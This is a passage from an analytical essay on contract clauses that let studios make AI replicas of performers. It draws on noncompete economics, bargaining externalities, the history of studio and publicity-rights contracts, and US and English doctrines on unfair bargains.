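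Johnson and Lipsitz tested the model on independent hair salons, where a departing stylist can take clients with her. They surveyed 218 owners in 2015, and 30 per cent had required their latest hire to sign a noncompete. With each extra applicant for the job, the new stylist was 1.2 percentage points more likely to have signed one. Noncompetes were also more common where minimum wages were higher at salons that employed their stylists, but the minimum wage had no clear effect at salons that used independent contractors, whom minimum-wage law does not cover. In the version published in 2020, Johnson and Lipsitz found that weaker labour markets and higher minimum wages led to more noncompetes only at salons where the clause probably harmed the worker more than it benefited the owner. The sample is small, and only between 4 and 31 per cent of the owners they approached replied, but the contrast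 with contractors is hard to explain in other ways.

The effect should be strongest in union jobs where the agreement sets pay but not replica terms, as was broadly the case before 2023. An agreement can close this gap by setting a price for the replica too, as the American commercials contract does. The effect should be weaker for non-union voice actors, whose fees have no union minimum. It can still occur if a client advertises a fixed fee and a hundred people apply, because the applicants can then compete only on the other terms.

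Johnson and Lipsitz also found that minimum-wage rises reduced employment only where courts would not enforce noncompetes, which suggests that the clauses preserved some jobs. Similarly, a production that hires thirty extras at union scale because it can scan them might hire only twenty if it could not.

### What one signature costs other performers

A replica clause can also harm performers other than the one who signs it. Suppose a studio offers the clause to ten performers. Each is paid $500 for signing, but each signature lets producers hire performers for less future work, which costs all ten, including the signer, $100 each. A performer is therefore $400 better off signing than refusing, whatever the others do. If all ten sign, each gains $500 and loses $1,000, ending up $500 worse off than if nobody had signed.

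Holding out alone does not help, because a performer who refuses while the other nine sign still loses $900. The studio does not have to offer as much as $500, either. Signing adds only $100 to her loss, so she will accept $101. If all ten accept, each ends up $899 worse off. The studio pays about $1,000 for signatures that cost the performers $10,000 in work, and it would do so even if the replicas were worth only $2,000 to it.

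Segal's *Contracting with Externalities* (1999) proves a general version of this. In its basic model, one buyer makes public take-it-or-leave-it offers to many people, who decide simultaneously, and each person's welfare depends on what the others accept. The buyer need only pay each person enough to make signing better than being the only one to refuse. If signatures also harm those who refuse, refusing becomes less attractive as others sign, so the buyer has a reason to sign up too many people. One application the paper surveys is the "yellow dog" contract, in which a worker promises not to join a union and so weakens the other workers' bargaining position.

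In that model, performers accept less than they lose because replicas also harm people who refuse to sign. If only the signers lost work, a performer could avoid the whole loss by refusing, so she would want $1,000 to sign, and ten signatures would cost the studio the full $10,000. Replicas do seem to harm people who refuse, such as extras who lose crowd work to other people's scans. Segal also studied private offers, which are closer to how studios hire. With private offers, the buyer cannot convince one signer that it will limit its deals with others, and it again signs too many people if each signature harms the others.

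Segal's model has a single buyer, but performers deal with many studios and clients. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues studied a related problem, with one buyer and with several, in *Too Much Data* (2022). In their model, people sell personal data to online platforms, and one person's data also reveal something about others. The platforms make take-it-or-leave-it offers, and people differ in how much they value privacy.

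Acemoglu and colleagues begin with one platform and two users whose data are almost perfectly correlated. The platform values information about each user at 1, and the first user values her privacy at ½, so she sells. Her data reveal nearly everything about the second user, who then has little left to protect and sells for almost nothing. The second user's data in turn reveal the first user's information, so the first user's price also falls to near zero. The result is still efficient if the second user values her privacy at 1 or less, but it can be arbitrarily inefficient if she values it much more. They found that competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse.

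Voice recordings work in a similar way when a company uses them to train a general speech model. A client who wants a warm, middle-aged narrator can get one from a model trained on other people, so one narrator's refusal protects her very little and her recordings fetch a low price. A star is safer because other people's recordings reveal little about how she sounds. The comparison is limited because the harm in the data model is that a platform can predict someone, whereas the narrator loses work. It supports the claim that refusal becomes less valuable as others sign, but we cannot use it to estimate how large the loss is.

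Two sources give rough evidence that replica clauses can hurt performers who did not sign them. In a June 2026 press release, the National Association of Voice Actors in the United States said that 21 per cent of the voice actors in its survey had knowingly lost work to synthetic voices, six percentage points more than a year earlier. However, those voices may not have come from colleagues who signed replica clauses. *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility* (Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz, 2025) provides better evidence, though not from acting, that contract terms can hurt people outside the contract. It found that when one state makes noncompetes easier to enforce, workers across the state border are affected too.

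Ten performers who could agree to refuse together would each save $500, which is one reason performers bargain collectively. In December 2025 the British union Equity asked 7,746 film and television performers whether they would refuse digital scanning on set in order to win AI protections. Screen Daily's *Equity AI ballot* reports that turnout was 75 per cent and that 99 per cent of those voting said yes. The ballot was only indicative, and it did not test how many of these performers would refuse a scan on their own, with a part at stake.

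### How often people read and negotiate

A performer can weigh a clause only if she has noticed it, and will bargain over it only if she thinks she can. The best figures again come from noncompetes. Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2021), in *Noncompete Agreements in the U.S. Labor Force*, surveyed 11,505 American workers and job-seekers in 2014. Of those with a noncompete, 10 per cent had tried to negotiate its terms or get something in return, 88 per cent just read and signed it, and 6.7 per cent did not read it. Only 17 per cent had consulted a friend, a relative or a lawyer.

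Of the people who did not negotiate, 52 per cent said this was because they thought the terms were reasonable, 41 per cent because they assumed they could not negotiate, and roughly a fifth because they feared creating tension or losing the job. Among workers with a noncompete, 11.4 per cent thought they would still have been hired if they had refused to sign, and 61.6 per cent thought they would not.

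About a third of them first heard of the clause after accepting the job, and their answers differ from those of people who knew in advance.

| | Told before accepting the job | Told afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to negotiate | 11.6% | 6% |
| Did not negotiate because the terms seemed reasonable | 55% | 46% |
| Did not negotiate because they assumed they could not | 38% | 48% |
| Earnings compared with similar workers without a noncompete | 9.7% higher | No clear difference |

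The actor with the rider is in the right-hand column, but the formula suggests that she may have more bargaining power than she thinks. A week before the shoot, the producer could have replaced her at no cost. On the morning of the shoot, with a crew waiting, replacing her might cost several thousand dollars, so the producer's outside option is much worse. She may sign anyway because she does not know this, or because she expects the casting director to remember her as difficult if she refuses. A background actor has no such advantage if someone else in the holding area can take her place within minutes.

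The noncompete figures are only a rough guide to replica clauses. Starr and colleagues surveyed people in all kinds of jobs, most of whom start a new one far less often than an actor does. Performers may be more used to contracts, and some have agents who read them, but a replica clause is newer and its consequences are harder to picture. The survey can also miss people who do not know what they signed. Among those who had ever agreed to a noncompete, 8.8 per cent said they had signed at least one without realising it. People who answer online surveys may also differ from those who do not, and the response rate was between 2 and 23 per cent.

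A clause that no court would enforce can still change what people do. *Noncompete agreements, bargaining, and wages*, a US Bureau of Labor Statistics article, notes evidence that workers believe their noncompetes bind them even where the law makes them unenforceable. Starr and colleagues found noncompetes almost as common in states that do not enforce them as in states that do. A background actor who signs a voucher that her union regards as void may likewise never challenge a later use of her scan.

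Direct evidence on performers is much thinner. NAVA's *The State of Voiceover* (2026) collected 1,379 responses in January and February 2026 through social media posts, voiceover groups and a mailing list of about 4,000 people. Respondents were self-selected, and people worried about AI were probably more likely to answer. NAVA asked whether they had agreed to let someone else make a synthetic version of their voice, and how much it had earned them in 2025. It did not ask whether a client had made agreeing a condition of the job, which would matter most here.

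The *Open Letter to Studios and Producers* (2026) says that a major studio insisted on an AI clause in contracts for child voice actors on a long-running animated series, and refused to remove it with an attitude of "take it or leave it". This is one side's account of one negotiation, so it cannot show how common the practice is.

### The case for standard terms

Few people negotiate the terms of a car rental or a bank account, and most of those contracts are acceptable. A production that hires three hundred extras saves everyone time by giving them all the same form. Producers have a reason to offer all performers decent terms if enough performers compare forms and turn down the bad ones, and producers cannot tell in advance which performers will. This protection depends on performers reading the forms and having other work to go to, so it is weak where a hundred people want each part.

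A replica clause can also solve what economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose a studio spends heavily on a replica for a long fight sequence, and the actor can refuse permission until the last week of editing. She could then demand far more than the permission was worth at the start. A studio that foresees this may not build the replica, and both lose. Agreeing on permission in advance prevents that. But this argument justifies only a clause covering that film, not one covering "any project", because the studio has not yet invested in other projects.

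Defenders of these clauses also argue that performers are paid for them, since a worker who dislikes a clause will want a higher fee to accept it. Under the Nash formula, the fee does rise, by enough to cover the performer's whole cost from the rider plus half of any net gain. The phrase "full payment for these rights" might then be accurate, because the fee includes a price for the replica. But the fee cannot include that price if an actor gets scale with or without the rider.

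The 9.7 per cent pay premium among workers who had early notice of their noncompetes fits this argument. But Starr and colleagues warn against treating it as causal, since employers that use noncompetes may pay better anyway, and most of their respondents said they received nothing for signing.

Changes in the law provide a stronger test. If employers pay workers for accepting noncompetes, pay should fall when the clauses disappear. Oregon banned them for hourly workers in 2008, and Lipsitz and Starr (2019), in *Low-Wage Workers and the Enforceability of Non-Compete Agreements*, found that hourly wages rose by 2 to 3 per cent on average. Potter and colleagues followed the same workers over several years and found that, after signing, pay grew more slowly for people with little education and faster for people with more. The difference between the day player and the star seems similar, with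 better-placed workers getting something in return.

Part of the Oregon result may not apply to replicas. A noncompete lowers pay by stopping a worker from taking a better offer, but the rider leaves an actor free to work for anyone. The rider weakens her position only to the extent that producers can use her replica, or someone else's, instead of hiring her. A studio with a scan of a background actor may already be able to do that.

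## How entertainment contracts have transferred control over performers

The rider leaves an actor free to work for anyone, but for about a century the companies that hired performers wanted to restrict that freedom. Theatres and film studios needed performers in person, so their contracts controlled where performers could work and for how long. Courts and legislatures slowly limited that control. Companies later began to buy rights in performers' images as well, and few of the older limits apply to those rights.

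### Barring a singer from other stages

In November 1851 the singer Johanna Wagner agreed to appear for three months at Her Majesty's Theatre in London, which Benjamin Lumley ran, and not to sing for any other theatre during that time. Frederick Gye of the Royal Italian Opera at Covent Garden then offered her more money, and she accepted. The Spectator reported that in April 1852 Lumley asked a court to stop her from singing there, her father from permitting it, and Gye from accepting her services.

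In *Lumley v Wagner*, Lord St Leonards would not order Wagner to sing for Lumley, but he ordered her not to sing for anyone else. *Warner Bros. v. Nelson* (Broderick 2021) gives several reasons why American courts refuse to order someone to perform. The order would be hard to enforce, an unwilling performer may do the job badly, and forced physical labour would breach the constitutional ban on involuntary servitude. An order to stay off other stages is easier to enforce, because the court only needs to know whether the performer appeared on one.

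The order in *Lumley v Wagner* still put pressure on the performer. Wagner could return to Lumley or do other work until the summer. Giving up singing for three months might be acceptable, but giving it up for years would be much harder. Williston, in *The Law of Contracts*, calls the case the leading authority for enforcing promises not to work elsewhere in personal service contracts. The principle also applied to longer engagements.

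Lumley also sued Gye, and *Lumley v Gye* (1853) established that someone who knowingly persuades a performer to break her contract can owe her employer damages. Waddams (2009) writes in *Johanna Wagner and the rival opera houses* that people have regarded the two cases ever since as deciding fundamental questions of English private law.

English judges granted injunctions against performing elsewhere even when the performer was not a star. In 1893 a ballet teacher, who took a percentage of her pupils' wages under six-year contracts, sued to stop two of them from performing at another theatre. A pupil's lawyer argued that *Lumley* concerned an irreplaceable prima donna, but the court declined to rank performers by excellence. California exempted low-paid performers from such injunctions. From 1919 its courts could grant one only if the services were unique and the pay was at least $6,000 a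 year, which Broderick puts at about $100,000 in today's money.

### The studio contract

American film studios used long contracts to control actors. Between about 1929 and 1945, when eight companies collected 95 per cent of the industry's revenue, a studio usually signed an actor for five or seven years. It could drop her at regular intervals, commonly every six months, but she could not leave. It chose her roles and could lend her to another studio. If she refused a part, it could suspend her without pay and add the lost time to the end of her contract. The actor David Niven wrote that some actors gave "twelve or fourteen sulfurous years" to a seven-year contract.

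These clauses reinforced one another. A suspended actor earned nothing from her studio and had promised not to work for any other. She could not wait out the contract, because the studio could add the time she spent waiting to its term. The studio might lose very little by suspending her. Warner Bros. once calculated that it had paid $57,690 to replace Olivia de Havilland in four films she had refused, when it would have paid her $60,165. All four films made a profit, though they might have earned more with her. In terms of the bargaining formula, the contract left her with a very poor outside option and the studio with a good one.

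The studios could defend long contracts as protection for their investment in acting lessons, voice training and publicity, since an actor who became famous could otherwise take the benefit to a rival. Actors also got some security. But this argument, another version of the hold-up problem, supports only a term long enough for the studio to recover its money, not one it could keep extending.

Bette Davis challenged her Warner Bros. contract in 1936. She had just won an Academy Award and wanted better roles, more pay and no more than four films a year. Jack Warner, who ran the studio, would raise her pay only if every other term stayed the same. She went to England to make a film for another producer, and Warner Bros. sued her in London. Her barrister, Sir William Jowitt, pointed out that if she refused to act for anyone until the contract expired, the studio's right to extend it meant that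 it never would. He called this "a life sentence". The next day the studio's barrister gave up that right for the purposes of the case. The judge then barred her from acting for anyone else for three years or the rest of her contract, whichever was shorter.

Broderick found in the studio's archive that its English lawyers had considered the suspension clause the hardest to defend. They advised limiting future extensions, perhaps to six weeks or to the time needed to finish the film in production. The studio's general counsel at first thought the idea deserved serious consideration but later concluded that nothing in the English case made the clause invalid. Warner Bros. went on suspending actors and extending their contracts.

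### Seven calendar years

Since 1872, California had refused to enforce personal service contracts against an employee beyond a fixed period, which might have limited studios' control over performers. But the legislature lengthened that period from two years to five in 1919 and to seven in 1931. The trade paper *Variety* reported that year that actors saw the last change as an advantage only to the producer. Warner Bros. interpreted the limit as seven years of actual work, not counting time on suspension.

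De Havilland signed with the studio in April 1936, while she was a minor, and a Los Angeles court approved the contract as "just, fair and conscionable". It ran for 52 weeks, and the studio could renew it six times. By 1943 the studio had used all six options. It had also suspended her for about 25 weeks, mostly for turning down roles she thought unsuitable, and claimed she still owed it those weeks. In August 1943 she asked a court to declare that the contract had ended.

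De Havilland won, and the studio appealed. In *De Haviland v. Warner Bros. Pictures* (1944), which misspells her name, the California Court of Appeal held that seven years meant seven calendar years. The judges thought that counting only years of service would be a drastic change in state policy, and that the legislature would have stated such a change plainly if it had wanted one.

Warner Bros.'s other argument, which bears more directly on replicas, was that the limit existed only for employees' benefit, so an employee could waive it, and that de Havilland had done so by breaching her contract. The court answered that if she could waive the limit by her conduct, she could also waive it by agreement. Everyone who signed a contract for more than seven years would then have waived it by signing, and the law would protect nobody. The judges also explained that people need a chance to change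 employers because their health may decline, they may have children to raise, and their work may be worth more as they gain experience.

These reasons apply whether or not the employee signed freely. De Havilland won because the statute set a limit that she could not waive by signing a contract. She did not have to show that the studio had coerced or exploited her. She did not dispute its right to suspend her, and a court had approved the contract as fair.

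The ruling was one of several causes of the studio system's end. In 1948 the US Supreme Court ruled against the studios in an antitrust case, which led the five largest to sell their theatres, and television was drawing audiences away. Studios laid off many of the people they had under contract, and leading actors moved to freelance work, with agents negotiating their deals. The seven-year rule remains in force. Recording artists and boxers have used it to challenge long contracts, although a special provision makes it harder for recording artists to use.

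The rule covers contracts "to render personal service". An actor who signs the rider owes the studio no service once her day on set is over, so the studio could argue that the rule does not limit its use of her replica, even decades later.

### A right that companies could buy

In the early 1950s, Bowman and Topps sold chewing gum with baseball cards and paid players for permission to print their pictures. Bowman, which Haelan Laboratories later bought, wanted exclusive rights. Many players also signed with Topps, and Bowman sued Topps for interfering with its contracts, much as Lumley had sued Gye. According to the federal trial court's decision in *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum Co* (1953), the dispute involved rights in over five hundred players, many of whom had signed several contracts.

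Topps's lawyer protested that the players were not Bowman's "bond slaves". Topps argued that a player who let Bowman print his picture had only agreed not to sue Bowman for invading his privacy. The right of privacy under New York law was personal, Topps said, so the player could not transfer it, and Bowman had nothing to enforce against other companies.

The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument in *Haelan Laboratories, Inc. v. Topps Chewing Gum, Inc.* (1953). Judge Jerome Frank wrote that, apart from privacy, a man has a right in the publicity value of his photograph, which he can grant to someone else without also transferring a business. He suggested calling it a "right of publicity". He reasoned that this right would usually earn famous people no money unless they could sell it exclusively.

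One group of contracts in the case shows what a transferable right adds. Russell Publishing, an independent company, had persuaded some players to break their promises to Bowman and had then passed its contracts on to Topps. Topps had not caused those breaches, so it was not liable for interference. But a player who had already granted Bowman his right of publicity could not grant it to Russell while Bowman's grant lasted, so Bowman could sue Topps for knowingly using that player's picture.

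Most lawyers have read *Haelan* as a victory for the players because it gave them something to sell. Mundy-Jackson, in *How the Right of Publicity, Privacy, and Personhood Should Guide Judicial Skepticism*, describes the case as the first formal recognition of a right that courts have generally treated as property. The economic argument for this reading is that an advertiser should pay more for an exclusive right that it can enforce against every rival, and that the player should get part of the difference.

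Rothman (2012) argues in *The Inalienable Right of Publicity* that the decision served the company instead. She calls the person depicted the "identity-holder" and the owner of the right to exploit that person's identity the "publicity-holder". They are the same person until the right is transferred, after which their interests can conflict. A company that owns a player's right can use it against a rival, and also to stop the player from appearing on another company's cards. The players could earn money without a transferable right, since both gum companies were already paying them.

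In 2012 Rothman still thought that the court in *Haelan* had created a new right. After studying the case records, Rothman concluded in *The Right of Publicity's Intellectual Property Turn* (2019) that the case was a contract dispute. No player was a party to it. New York's privacy statute already required companies to get a player's written permission, and the judges seem not to have known how far it protected famous people. When the case returned to the trial court, the parties resumed arguing about contracts, and they settled after Topps bought out Haelan's successor. New York's highest court later rejected any right of publicity separate from the state's privacy statute.

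Rothman's evidence that the players already had rights and income is strong, but it does not prove that they gained nothing, because nobody knows how much less Bowman would have paid for weaker exclusivity. Still, how much a player gained depended on what he could negotiate when he signed, and he gave up control for as long as the grant lasted.

Rothman also links the right of publicity to the film industry. Melville Nimmer was a lawyer for Paramount Pictures when he published the most influential article in its favour in 1954. She thinks it was no coincidence that the right emerged soon after the studios lost their hold over actors through long contracts. Nimmer also wanted animals to have the right, which would have enriched the company that owned the dog Lassie. This evidence is circumstantial, and Paramount may have had no part in what Nimmer wrote. Whatever Nimmer's motives, courts and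 scholars came to describe the right as freely transferable.

### Releases with no end date

Many people give up control of their images by signing releases that let others use them. The actress Brooke Shields was a child when a photographer took nude pictures of her under releases her mother had signed. Shields later tried to stop him from using the pictures, but in *Shields v. Gross* (1983), New York's highest court held that she could not undo her mother's consent. Rothman notes that Shields had to get permission to print the pictures in her own autobiography.

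In *Faloona v. Hustler Magazine* (1986), a pornographic magazine had republished photographs of unclothed children whose parents had signed releases for the pictures. A federal appeals court upheld the releases. According to Rothman, neither the parents nor the children could withdraw permission, even after the children grew up.

Contract law ordinarily lets people escape agreements they made as minors, but these children were bound by agreements they had not made. De Havilland had also been a minor when she signed with Warner Bros., and a statute released her seven years after she started work. Shields had no comparable statute.

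Adults could also lose control over uses they had not expected. The baseball player Orlando Cepeda granted a company exclusive rights to put his name and image on sporting goods. The company let a meat processor use his name and image in an advertisement, and in 1968 a court allowed this over his objection. In 1993 a model lost a claim over the use of his image in a Nintendo game because his agent, to whom he had assigned his rights, had approved the use.

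College athletes had a similar dispute with the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs most American college sport. From 2009, former players sued over the licensing of their identities for video games. They alleged that colleges made them permanently give up commercial use of their images in order to play. Mundy-Jackson, citing the players' complaint, reports that the NCAA claimed its perpetual rights prevented it from paying even former players. But Rothman found that the forms the athletes signed seemed to grant much less than the NCAA claimed. An organisation can benefit from a broad claim until someone has the money and patience to challenge it, as with noncompetes that workers obey although no court would enforce them.

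Television talent shows have put broad transfers of rights into their standard release forms. The *America's Got Talent* release that Rothman examined gave the producers exclusive and perpetual rights to a contestant's name, likeness and voice, both in connection with the show and "otherwise". It also let them stop former contestants from appearing in public or promoting their acts. *American Idol* refused anyone who already had an agreement about the use of their name, voice or likeness, so a broad release for one programme could make a singer ineligible for another. According to Mundy-Jackson, the *America's Got Talent* release was still perpetual in 2023 and covered media not yet invented, though whether such wording covers AI replicas is a separate question.

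According to Rothman, writing in 2012, record companies often limited their use of a musician's identity to promoting recordings made under the contract. That weakens any claim that producers need unlimited rights to promote a programme.

### Who set the limits

Some of the most effective limits on control over performers needed both a legislature and a court. California's legislature wrote the seven-year rule, but the studios worked around it until de Havilland sued. She took a serious risk, and Jack Warner tried to stop other studios from hiring her. Congress had also passed the antitrust laws long before the courts used them against the studios. Judges acting without a statute had a more mixed record. They refused to force anyone to perform, but they also granted the injunctions that gave exclusive contracts much of their power.

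Organised performers can set limits through minimum terms. An edition of Film Daily's year book lists terms that producers accepted for actors, including extra pay for holiday work and a restriction on asking an actor to waive any of the terms. The restriction addresses the same problem as the court's ruling for de Havilland, because a protection has little effect if the employer can get each actor to sign it away.

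Some states have also limited transfers of the right of publicity. Nebraska forbids them, and Illinois allows voluntary transfers but bars creditors from taking the right. In 2006 a California court refused to transfer O. J. Simpson's right of publicity to the family of Ronald Goldman, who were trying to collect on a $33.5 million civil judgment against Simpson for the deaths of Goldman and Nicole Brown Simpson. The judge compared the transfer to involuntary servitude. Courts have usually been much more willing to uphold a transfer that someone agreed to, even if the person had little choice about signing.

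Perpetual releases still face few general limits. College athletes are a partial exception. In 2021, the NCAA began to let athletes sell their own endorsements, after California and other states passed laws allowing it. The change did not by itself cancel releases that former athletes had already signed.

Rothman found that contract law had seldom limited or invalidated transfers of publicity rights. According to the leading treatise on the subject, it is likely to do so only where there is duress, fraud or some other reason to doubt consent. Courts have refused to enforce some harsh entertainment contracts, notably in *Schroeder v Macaulay* (1974) and *Buchwald v. Paramount* (1990), but those cases concerned a songwriter's deal with his publisher and a writer's share of a film's profits, not control over anyone's face or voice.

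## Unconscionability and other legal tests of an unequal bargain

Courts usually enforce a contract without asking whether it was a good deal. An actor who signed the rider and later regrets it needs a legally recognised reason to get out of it. She can plead fraud if the studio lied about what the rider meant. She might plead duress if the studio threatened to withhold a job it had already promised her, though a judge would ask why she did not refuse and sue for the day's pay. Unconscionability, which requires neither a lie nor a threat, allows a court to refuse to enforce a contract, or one clause of it, when the stronger side obtained it unfairly and the terms are also unfair. English judges have used a different legal doctrine to help songwriters, and European Union data protection law has its own test of whether someone consented freely.

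### Procedure, substance and the sliding scale

The modern American doctrine owes much to the D.C. Circuit's *Ora Lee Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Company* (1965), a federal appeal over a store's instalment contracts. Williams had bought household goods from the store since 1957. A clause in its printed form spread each payment across everything she still owed for, so she owned none of it until she had paid for all of it. In April 1962 she bought a stereo for $514.95. The store knew she was supporting herself and seven children on $218 a month from the government. She soon missed payments, and the store sued to take back every item she had bought since December 1957, although she had paid $1,400 of the $1,800 her purchases had cost.

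In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965), the D.C. Circuit held that courts can refuse to enforce unconscionable contracts. The lower court had condemned the store's conduct but thought it lacked that power. Judge Skelly Wright wrote that unconscionability generally includes "an absence of meaningful choice" on one side and terms that unreasonably favour the other. He thought that gross inequality of bargaining power can remove meaningful choice, and that hiding important terms in fine print also counts against the stronger party. When someone with little power signs a harsh contract without knowing its terms, she has probably never consented to all of them.

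The judges sent the case back without deciding whether Williams's contracts were unconscionable, because the trial court had made no findings on the point. Judge Danaher, who dissented, thought Williams seemed to have known exactly where she stood, and worried about poor customers who need credit that stores will give only on hard terms. The decision still became a standard teaching case, and by 1976 every major American casebook on contracts included it (Farr, 2023, *The Other Walker Thomas*).

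California's courts have since made the test more definite. Procedural unconscionability is oppression or surprise in how the parties made the deal, resulting from unequal bargaining power. Substantive unconscionability is harsh or one-sided terms. In *Armendariz v. Foundation Health Psychcare Services* (2000), the Supreme Court of California explained that a judge needs some of both to find a contract unconscionable, but the harsher the terms, the less evidence of an unfair process is necessary, and vice versa. Lawyers call this the sliding scale.

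The employees in *Armendariz* had agreed, as a condition of their jobs, to take any claim of wrongful dismissal to an arbitrator instead of a court. The employer did not have to arbitrate its own claims, and the agreement limited the employees' damages to the pay they lost before the arbitration. The court noted that such a clause stands between a person and a necessary job, and that the pressure to accept it may be acute for "all but the most sought-after employees". It did not ask whether the employees had misunderstood the agreement. An actor who understands the rider and signs it for the money can therefore still claim unconscionability.

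The employer argued that the one-sidedness hardly mattered because it was unlikely ever to sue workers at their level. The judges replied that this was no reason to exempt its own claims. A stronger party may impose a one-sided term if it can show a real business need, but wanting to maximise its advantage does not count as one. The court refused to enforce any of the agreement.

In *OTO, L.L.C. v. Kho* (2019), a car dealership had a junior employee bring a dense arbitration agreement to a mechanic's workstation and wait a few minutes for him to sign it. According to *Sliding Scales of Justice*, a study of California's approach, the Supreme Court of California found the agreement unconscionable largely on procedural grounds, because of how the dealership had obtained it. The assistant who hands an actor a rider on the morning of the shoot is doing much the same thing, though the actor has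 the advantage of reading three short sentences rather than a page of legal language.

Where the performer sues also matters. According to the same study, California courts decide many more unconscionability cases than courts in other states and use the sliding scale far more often. In a state that doesn't use the scale, a performer may need strong evidence of both an unfair process and unfair terms.

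### Why unequal power is not enough

Most people who take a job have less bargaining power than the employer. If that alone voided a contract, an actor in a small part could not make a binding agreement with a studio even for an ordinary day's filming, and studios would be wary of hiring her. Courts therefore treat unequal bargaining power as a reason to examine a contract's terms.

The Supreme Court of California's *Graham v. Scissor-Tail, Inc* (1981) is an example in which the performers' side had more bargaining power. Bill Graham, a successful concert promoter, arranged to stage shows by the musician Leon Russell in 1973. The contracts were on a form issued by Russell's union, the American Federation of Musicians, and sent all disputes to the union's executive board. One concert lost about $63,000 and another made about $98,000, and Graham and Russell's company disagreed over who bore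 the loss. The union awarded Russell's company about $53,000 without a hearing, then reopened the matter and reached the same result after a hearing before a former union officer.

The court held that the form was a contract of adhesion despite Graham's fame. Every prominent concert artist belonged to the union, and the union forbade members to sign any other form, so Graham had to accept it or stay out of the business.

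Finding the form adhesive was "the beginning and not the end of the analysis". A court will enforce such a contract unless a term is unconscionable or falls outside what the weaker party could reasonably expect. Graham could not claim surprise, because he had signed thousands of union contracts with similar clauses. He won because the arbitrator was the other side's union. The judges said they would refuse to enforce such a clause in any circumstances, so the unequal bargaining power had little effect on the result. They left the rest of the contract in place and gave the parties a chance to choose another arbitrator.

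That point about experience could hurt performers. An actor who sees the rider for the first time can say she never expected to license her likeness for every future project. By her fiftieth rider, she is in Graham's position and can no longer claim surprise.

Advocate's *Analyzing unconscionability in arbitration agreements*, a guide for trial lawyers, reports that California treats a term as unconscionable only if it is so one-sided that it shocks the conscience.

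### Net profits and the limits of a victory

*Buchwald v. Paramount* is the best-known attempt to use unconscionability against a film studio. In 1983 the humorist Art Buchwald sold Paramount a short film treatment, which Alain Bernheim was to produce. Together they were due $265,000 in fixed fees and at least 19 per cent of any net profits. Paramount abandoned the project, but in 1988 it released *Coming to America*, which a judge found was based on the treatment. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood's Ledger Domain* (1991), the film had brought in more than $150 million for the studio, yet Paramount's accounts showed no net profit.

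The contract defined "net profits" much more narrowly than an accountant would. The studio deducted production costs, distribution costs, its own percentage fees and payments to anyone with a share of gross receipts, including Murphy, who had 15 per cent. In December 1990 Judge Harvey Schneider held that it was a contract of adhesion and that seven parts of the formula were unconscionable. For example, Paramount had charged 15 per cent for its own overhead on top of an overhead charge for Murphy's company.

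Nobody had tricked the plaintiffs. Bernheim's agent was a senior executive at William Morris, one of the largest talent agencies. Schneider thought this did not matter because Bernheim lacked "clout" and the studio would not negotiate the formula. If other judges followed him, an actor could still claim unconscionability even if she had an agent.

Goldberg (1997), in *The Net Profits Puzzle*, called the reasoning fuzzy at best. He pointed out that a star like Murphy has enough power to avoid net profits, a producer like Bernheim has some power and gets a court to rewrite his deal, and people with no power receive no share of profits, so they have no unconscionable formula to complain about. This objection is much weaker against a replica clause, because a studio can impose one on a background actor as easily as on a producer. Goldberg also noted that Schneider left Paramount's distribution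 fee untouched, so a studio could raise that fee by a few per cent and end up where it started. This point applies directly to replica clauses, since a studio that could not call the day's pay "full payment" might add one dollar for the replica.

Goldberg also thought the formula sensibly left the studio free to add a star later, which could raise everyone's expected earnings. Paramount had instead argued that its few hits must pay for its failures, but it dropped this defence, apparently to avoid disclosing how profitable its films were. That left Schneider without an explanation for the terms. A studio that refused to show how it uses scans could likewise leave a court without an explanation for a replica clause.

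In 1994 another California trial judge rejected a similar challenge by two producers of *Batman*, a huge success that was still $20 million short of net profits. One of the producers had been general counsel of MGM, and the judge thought nobody was less likely to have signed such a contract under pressure. He also found no proof that the overhead charges exceeded the studio's actual overhead.

Schneider awarded Buchwald $150,000 and Bernheim $750,000. Paramount appealed, and the parties settled in 1995. Thursby (2009), in *Alain Bernheim and Art Buchwald*, reports that the settlement was $825,000 and that the trial court's judgment was vacated. The Deseret News' *Paramount Settles with Buchwald over America* put the settlement at more than $1 million. Goldberg cites an estimate that the litigation cost $12 million in total. The case set no binding precedent, and according to Backstage, a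 trade paper for actors, people other than stars kept signing the same terms.

### The English route

Tony Macaulay was about 21 and unknown when he signed a music publisher's standard form in 1966. It gave the publisher his exclusive services for five years, or ten if his royalties passed £5,000, and the worldwide copyright in everything he wrote. The publisher could end the contract at a month's notice or transfer it to another company, but Macaulay could not end it. The publisher had no duty to publish any of his songs.

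In *Instone v A. Schroeder Music Publishing Company Ltd* (1974), usually called *Schroeder v Macaulay*, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the agreement void under the doctrine of restraint of trade. *Restraint of Trade in Exclusive Service Contracts*, a note in the Sydney Law Review, explains that a contract restricting someone's freedom to work is void unless the restriction is reasonable both between the parties and for the public. The publisher had to justify its terms, especially because it had not negotiated them with an equal, and it failed to do so.

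The doctrine helps a performer because she need not prove that anyone hurried or deceived her, and the other side has to defend the restriction. But its scope is narrow, and because the rider is not exclusive, a judge might find no restraint to justify. If a voice actor instead granted an exclusive licence, promising not to let anyone else clone or record her for ten years, while the client had no duty to use her voice, her position would be close to Macaulay's.

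The UK Supreme Court (2020) has also narrowed the class of agreements that need justifying, excluding those that have become an accepted part of commercial life. The idea comes from Lord Wilberforce, who had in mind terms shaped by negotiation, competition and public opinion. A studio could argue that replica clauses are becoming standard, but an actor could answer that her clause was never negotiated. In *Schroeder*, Lord Diplock similarly put more trust in forms that both sides of a trade had worked out over time than in forms that one side dictated.

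A well-advised star has less chance of escaping a contract. In *Panayiotou v Sony Music Entertainment (UK) Ltd* (1994), the High Court rejected the singer George Michael's claim that his recording contract was a restraint of trade. He had renegotiated its terms with experienced advisers after becoming famous.

Lord Denning, of the English Court of Appeal, proposed a general rule on unfair bargains in *Lloyds Bank v Bundy* (1974), where an elderly farmer had mortgaged his house to his bank to support his son's failing business. Denning thought several older doctrines shared one principle, that the law should help a person who accepts very unfair terms without independent advice because need, ignorance or weakness has badly impaired his bargaining power and the other side has put pressure on him. The other two judges also ruled for the farmer, but on the established ground of undue influence,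 since he had relied on the bank's advice. That October, Denning applied his idea to members of the band Fleetwood Mac, whose former manager had signed them to long publishing agreements.

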